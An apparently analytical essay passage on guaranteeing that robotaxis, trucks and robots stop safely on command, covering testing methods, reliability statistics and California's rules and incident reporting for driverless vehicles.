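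Carrying a load also makes it harder for a robot to stop without falling. A robot that can kneel safely with empty hands may topple forward when holding a box in front of it. The robot at Siemens was carrying a one-inch cube, so we can learn little from its tests about heavier loads. ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* won't cover every load either, because it excludes dangerous ones such as molten metal and acids. Makers should state the heaviest load their stop works with, and design the robot so that it won't walk while carrying more.

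### A truck at highway speed

A truck at 65 mph covers 29 metres per second. If it brakes at 3 m/s² after a half-second delay, it needs about 155 metres to stop, and is then stationary in a lane of 65 mph traffic. Stopping on the shoulder would be much safer, but the truck needs its planning software to get there.

A falling speed limit could reconcile the two. After a stop signal, the safety controller would reduce the truck's maximum speed by one metre per second every second. The limit would reach zero after 29 seconds and about 420 metres, giving working software time to pull onto the shoulder. If the truck exceeded the limit, the controller would brake. A truck with failed software would still stop in its lane, but other drivers would have more time to react. If someone was in immediate danger, remote staff would need a separate command for full braking.

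Regulators can also keep vehicles off roads where nobody can guarantee an acceptable stop. In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order came after a Waymo failed to recognise a highway patrol blockade on Interstate 280, according to *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026). A ban avoids the problem on freeways, but driverless freight depends on them, so trucks will need a better solution.

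### Stopping and clearing the way

Most of the robotaxi obstructions that San Francisco's firefighters reported involved cars that wouldn't move, and a stop button that anyone can press would cause more of them. Stops caused by the button could also last longer. During the blackout, Waymos drove on by themselves after more than 96% of their long stops, but a car with its button pressed would have to wait for someone to release it. Stopped robotaxis also block one another, as Smith observed, so one press on a narrow street could hold up several.

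Stopping and clearing the way need separate guarantees. The stop guarantee covers the seconds in which a machine might injure someone. A clearance guarantee would cover the minutes after that, specifying how soon the machine must be out of an ambulance's path and how people can move it if both the software and the network have failed. Cruise's system combined the two jobs when it pulled over after hitting a pedestrian, and it dragged her along the road.

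Smith has spent four years pressing for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition in SAE's definitions. Such a standard would discourage companies from treating every stopped car as safe. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4.

Separating the guarantee that a vehicle will stop from the guarantee that it will be cleared away answers the objection only if cities get both. A button and a safety controller are mostly a one-off cost, while clearing the way takes staff and tow trucks for as long as the service runs, so companies would probably find the stop guarantee easier to accept. A city that required buttons first and left clearance for later could make its blocked streets worse.

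Adding a milder control might reduce the number of full stops. IBF Solutions says the normal stop on industrial robots is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. A robotaxi or delivery robot could similarly have a "wait" button that stops it for two minutes, which is often all a crew laying a hose needs.

Two buttons would force people to choose, which ISO 13850 is meant to avoid, but either would stop the machine equally fast. The wrong choice would matter only when the two minutes ran out, so the machine should sound a warning before it moves and let anyone nearby press the button again. If it has detected a collision, it should stay in place.

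## How a stop guarantee could be tested

A company can design its robotaxi to stop at the press of a button without knowing how often the button will fail. Five kinds of test would help it estimate the failure rate, starting with the stop circuit alone on a workbench and ending with a whole fleet in a simulated blackout. The pass marks in this table are proposals, except for California's 30-second limit for answering the phone.

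| Test | What to measure | Pass mark | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test with deliberate faults | Time from the stop signal to the brake command; whether the drive power goes off | Half a second; no single fault prevents the stop | How the whole machine behaves on a road |
| Track trial | Distance travelled after the press; any later movement | Under a metre from 3 mph; no movement until someone releases the stop | Scenes that nobody thought to stage |
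| Drill with untrained responders | Time until they have secured the vehicle and know that it will stay put | One minute, for nine people in ten | How people act when lives are at risk |
| Unannounced hotline calls | Time until someone who can hold or move the vehicle answers | 30 seconds, for at least 95% of calls | What happens when everyone calls at once |
| Load test | Delay on the hotline; time that cars spend blocking a lane | 30 seconds on the hotline; five minutes in a lane | A disaster unlike the one it imitates |

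The five minutes comes from an early version of California's SB 1246.

### Breaking the stop circuit on purpose

For a bench test, engineers connect the real button, safety controller, contactors and brakes to a computer that simulates the rest of the vehicle. The computer keeps sending commands to accelerate, as a faulty planner might, while someone presses the button. The engineers then repeat the test with one fault at a time (fault injection), such as a cut wire, a frozen main computer or one of the two contactors jammed shut.

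If one contactor jams, the other should still cut the power. But the machine no longer has a backup, so it should detect the fault and not start again until someone repairs it. A tester who recorded only whether the machine stopped would miss a design that could run for months on one working contactor.

Engineers should also test pairs of faults. Fifty possible faults make 1,225 pairs, which an automated bench could test in about 20 hours at one pair a minute. However, no bench can reproduce worn tyres on a wet hill or a humanoid losing its balance.

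### Reliability as a rate of dangerous failure

Fault injection shows how a circuit responds to a fault, but not how often faults occur. Two standards define levels by the rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that would keep the stop button from working when someone needed it. ISO 13849, which covers machinery, has five performance levels, from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Neither rate includes faults that stop the machine unnecessarily.

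| Dangerous failures per million hours | ISO 13849 level | IEC 61508 level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | a | None |
| 3 to 10 | b | SIL 1 |
| 1 to 3 | c | SIL 1 |
| 0.1 to 1 | d | SIL 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | e | SIL 3 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | None | SIL 4 |

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to meet at least performance level c. The Siemens factory design's rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours is well within the limit for level e.

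A low failure rate per machine can still matter in a large fleet. If Waymo's 4,000 cars ran around the clock, they would accumulate 96,000 hours a day. At one dangerous failure per million hours, the highest rate level d allows, one of those cars would lose its stop function about every ten days. At the Siemens rate, this would happen about once every four years.

A dead button looks like a working one until someone presses it, so regular checks matter as much as the failure rate. If dangerous failures occur at a rate of *λ* per hour and the company checks the button every *T* hours, a failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average. The chance that the button is dead at any moment is then about *λT*/2. At one failure per million hours, that chance is about 1 in 230 with a yearly check and about 1 in 83,000 with a daily check. Robotaxis return to a depot to charge anyway, so level d with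 a daily check seems a reasonable minimum.

### Staging an emergency on a track

In the simplest track trial, a robotaxi drives at 3 mph towards a dummy on the ground, and a tester walking beside it presses the button. The testers repeat this on a wet surface, on a slope, with the mobile connection off, and with the planning software still sending commands to drive forward. Remote staff then try to restart the car while the button is still pressed in, and the car should stay where it is.

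Testers could base the harder scenes on publicly reported incidents. They could fill a street with smoke and leave out the cones, as in Las Vegas, or put a dummy right beside the bumper, where Zoox's software once lost track of a fallen rider. They could also drive a fire engine towards the car in a single lane. A car that stopped and stayed there would meet its stop guarantee but fail to clear the way, so testers should score stopping and clearing the way separately.

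The California DMV already requires companies to test their vehicles in controlled conditions that imitate their intended surroundings before using public roads. But each company designs its own trials and decides whether its vehicle is safe. If an outside tester chose the scenarios on the day of the test, it would be harder for a company to tune its software to a known course.

### Drills with people who have never seen the machine

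Most responders will never train on most machines, so a drill should use people who haven't trained on the one being tested. The organisers would bring a police officer, firefighter or paramedic in full gear to the vehicle, without a briefing, and ask them to make it safe. The organisers would time the person until they had secured the vehicle and could correctly say that it would stay put. Some runs should take place at night with sirens on.

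One minute is a demanding limit. The officer in Austin followed Waymo's guide and needed about a minute and a half after reaching the car, although he also had to drive it away.

Some drills should involve several vehicles. SFMTA (2025) described a San Francisco fire crew that went to help injured people in an overturned car near a freeway ramp and found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped nearby. The crew couldn't tell from outside whether those cars would stay still, so it had to put up barriers to protect itself and the patients. An earlier draft of the DMV's rules required an outside indicator showing that a vehicle would remain stopped, but the DMV dropped this after industry objections, and the final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin. A drill with six cars would measure how the lack of an outside indicator affects a crew's work.

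Each responder can be tested only once as a newcomer to a vehicle, so large samples are expensive. Aurora has run more than 800 road tests with police and fire departments, but no company appears to have published timed results for responders who were new to its vehicle.

### Calling the hotline without warning

Dispatch centres are well suited to test the hotline because they need it. At random hours over several months, a dispatcher would call, name a real vehicle, and ask where it was and whether the employee could keep it stationary. The dispatcher would time the call until the employee answered both questions, because a receptionist could pick up quickly without being able to locate or hold the vehicle.

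The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) asked the California DMV to collect monthly figures on how many calls companies answered within 30 seconds, within one minute, within two minutes, or later. The DMV instead relies on a certification that a representative of each company signs under penalty of perjury. That should deter lies, but a company could honestly certify a hotline that works on ordinary days but fails in a blackout.

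Dispatchers could also test how long help takes to arrive by requesting a technician for a safely parked car. SFMTA says San Francisco has waited as long as 90 minutes for field staff, including when several vehicles were obstructing an emergency response.

### Imitating a blackout

For a load test, a company would send its real staff a surge of requests from simulated cars while dispatchers made test calls to the hotline. Some of the simulated cars should block one another, as they did in San Francisco. The staff should know the week of the test but not the hour, because the company could bring in extra people if it knew the exact time. Real cars will still need help during the test, so their requests must go to the front of the queue.

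A second exercise would cut the mobile connection to a few dozen cars on a closed site. Testers would record where the cars stopped, whether their buttons still worked and how long crews took to retrieve the cars. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications as well as overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. A federal advisory committee also recommended scenario planning in late 2024, but the US Department of Transportation has since disbanded the committee.

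In its rules, California asks companies to describe how they test their incident response plans, for example through simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an emergency. This can reveal that nobody has the dispatch centre's number, but it won't show how long the queue gets when hundreds of cars send help requests at once.

### How many trials are enough

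Suppose a tester presses a button *n* times and it works every time. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of such a perfect run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%. With any higher failure rate, a perfect run would be even less likely. Taking logarithms gives:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 100 presses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

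| Reliability to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

The drill therefore needs at least 29 people and the hotline test at least 59 calls. The Siemens team's humanoid stopped successfully 12 times, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%.

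Three thousand trials are easy for some tests and impractical for others. A fleet of 4,000 cars that checked every button daily would exceed 3,000 trials on the first day, while the same number of track trials, at ten minutes each, would take 500 hours.

The same arithmetic applies to test miles. California requires 50,000 of them at each phase before a company can deploy a light driverless vehicle. If a fault never appears in that distance, the company has shown only that it occurs less than about once every 17,000 miles. Cruise estimated that its collision fault could create a risk of serious injury at most once every 10 million miles. A 50,000-mile test would have had about a 0.5% chance of revealing that fault, and ruling out a fault that frequent takes 30 million miles in which it never appears.

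Showing by testing that a stop circuit meets the limit for level d would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years on one machine. A large fleet could accumulate those hours in about a month, but only once it was already on the road. Engineers therefore calculate the circuit's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, the number of backup channels and the share of faults that self-checks detect.

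### Failures that strike a whole fleet

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent, but cars in a fleet share software, maps, a mobile network and remote staff. A single update could disable every button overnight, so 3,000 successful presses on the old version are weak evidence that the button works on the new one.

Testing stop buttons on an ordinary day can make a fleet whose buttons all fail at once look safer than one whose buttons fail independently. For example, two fleets of 4,000 cars might both have buttons that fail one time in a thousand on average. If the failures in the first fleet are independent, about four buttons are broken at any time, and 3,000 presses would reveal about three failures. If every button in the second fleet works on 999 days out of 1,000 and all of them fail on the remaining day, the same test on one of the 999 days would reveal none.

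Backup parts can fail together if they share a cause of failure. If two contactors each fail once in 1,000 presses, independently, both will fail on the same press about once in a million presses. But if 5% of the failures have a shared cause, such as water in the housing, both will fail about once in 20,000. Under IEC 61508, engineers estimate this shared fraction, called the beta factor. Buying the two contactors from different makers can reduce it.

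For a fleet-wide failure, *n* is the number of fleet-wide events, so the San Francisco blackout was a single trial of how Waymo handles a blackout, even though it produced 1,593 long stops. Showing that at least nine blackouts in ten would go well would take 29 blackouts without a bad one. No city will wait for that evidence, so a stop guarantee has to rely more on design. The button should work without the network or the driving software, and companies should release each update to a few cars first and repeat the bench tests on every new version.

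### What companies and regulators test now

California's 2026 rules centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case must cover interactions with first responders, the response times of remote assistants, and the average and maximum delay on the wireless link. A company must submit a description of it when applying to change an existing deployment, for example to serve a new area. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the case. The rules set no number of trials and no pass mark for stopping.

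SFMTA predicted that every applicant would simply state that it had designed its vehicles to deal properly with responders. But police were reporting that when motorcycle officers escorted dignitaries through San Francisco, an officer had to stop directly in front of each driverless car to keep it from moving.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover and calls for independent assessment. Because it covers many kinds of machine, it reasonably doesn't set a stopping distance or a hotline response time. Two companies could therefore both follow it and give responders very different guarantees.

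Waymo has had the most extensive outside audits. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, compared Waymo's responder programme with guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and took part in the closed-course tests. Waymo (2025) later announced that TÜV SÜD had also audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. The auditors reviewed documents, interviewed staff and spent several days observing remote assistance, which they concluded followed the consortium's guidance. Waymo's announcements do not include response times or the number of trials or failures.

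Waymo announced the audit of its remote assistance programme in November 2025, and the blackout overwhelmed that programme a month later. The audit may still have been accurate, because a company can follow guidance and be unprepared for a surge that the guidance doesn't require it to rehearse.

NHTSA has no test for how a driverless vehicle behaves around responders. Jonathan Morrison told Bloomberg News that he wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. That would be much better than a general promise of safety, but manufacturers can easily prepare for a fixed, published test, so NHTSA should fix the pass mark and vary the scene. The UN's draft regulation wouldn't make up for the missing test, because it sets no response time for responders.

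### California's reports on stranded vehicles

Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought to stage. In California's new reports on each "vehicle immobilization", companies must give the time and coordinates, how long the vehicle was stuck, whether it got in responders' way, whether it stopped on rail tracks, and what finally moved it. The options for that last item include "driven by first responder".

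Another field records whether several of the company's vehicles got stuck at the same time within 50 metres of each other. That field would catch a cluster at one intersection but miss a blackout that stranded cars all over a city. Researchers could find a citywide stranding from the times and coordinates, if the DMV published them.

According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports from companies testing driverless vehicles began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports from deployed services were due by September 30. The first data should therefore already exist, but the DMV doesn't appear to have published any figures from these reports yet.

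When the figures come, they will probably be too low because they leave out cars that eventually drive off by themselves, as most did during the blackout. SFMTA warned that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for a remote assistant without its operator counting it. The definition seems to exclude vehicles moved by a remote assistant's command, yet the form lets a company answer that such a command moved the vehicle.

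Companies also judge for themselves whether a vehicle interfered with an emergency. SFMTA doubted that they judge this well. It described an incident in which driverless cars came too close to an emergency scene and then couldn't move, supposedly because responders and their equipment were too close to the cars.

The CPUC collects a broader measure. Operators with more than 300 passenger trips in a quarter must report "stoppage events", in which a vehicle has stopped when it should be moving. This includes cars that eventually drive off, but also some ordinary traffic delays. Waymo told the CPUC that, without an expert review of the stop, nobody can always be certain whether a stopped car needed its remote assistant's help. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* also lists redactions in the public versions of Waymo's reports as far back as 2022, with the company's confidentiality claims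 still "under review".

California's new data on hard braking will add little information about stops near people. According to the California State Assembly, the reporting requirement covers only vehicles with testing permits, and only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. SFMTA pointed out that San Francisco has almost no such roads apart from its freeways.

The best available check would be to compare the companies' reports with dispatch records. If a fire crew logged a blocked engine at 5:14 and the operator reported nothing, the DMV would have a specific incident to ask about.

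### Who should run the tests

Companies have to run the bench tests, because they have the hardware and need to repeat the tests with every update. An independent laboratory should watch a sample of the bench tests and run the track trials. The regulator should choose the laboratory and charge the company for its work, since a laboratory that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

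Fire departments and dispatch centres should run the drills and hotline calls, but they need to be paid for it. SFMTA complained that the DMV receives all the regulatory fees while local agencies bear the costs of adapting to driverless cars. Smith similarly wrote that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising the technology. The state would have to order the load tests, because no single city can make a company stress-test its whole remote operation.

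The results should be public, including the number of trials, every failure and the software version. A failure rate without the number of trials is almost useless, as the 3/*n* rule shows. Companies may object that the details would help attackers or competitors. A regulator could reasonably withhold details of an unfixed weakness for a few months, but records of late hotline answers are hardly trade secrets. *CA AB3061*, a 2024 California bill that didn't become law, would have made the DMV publish companies' reports, including those on unplanned stops.

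Tests would also give regulators a clearer way to end a restriction. When the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways in November, it cited robotaxis entering construction zones, according to *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents* (Price, 2026). Waymo can ask the DMV to lift such a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem, but the rules don't define what data would be enough. The DMV could require a set number of clean runs past staged construction zones and police blockades, with the layout changed each time.
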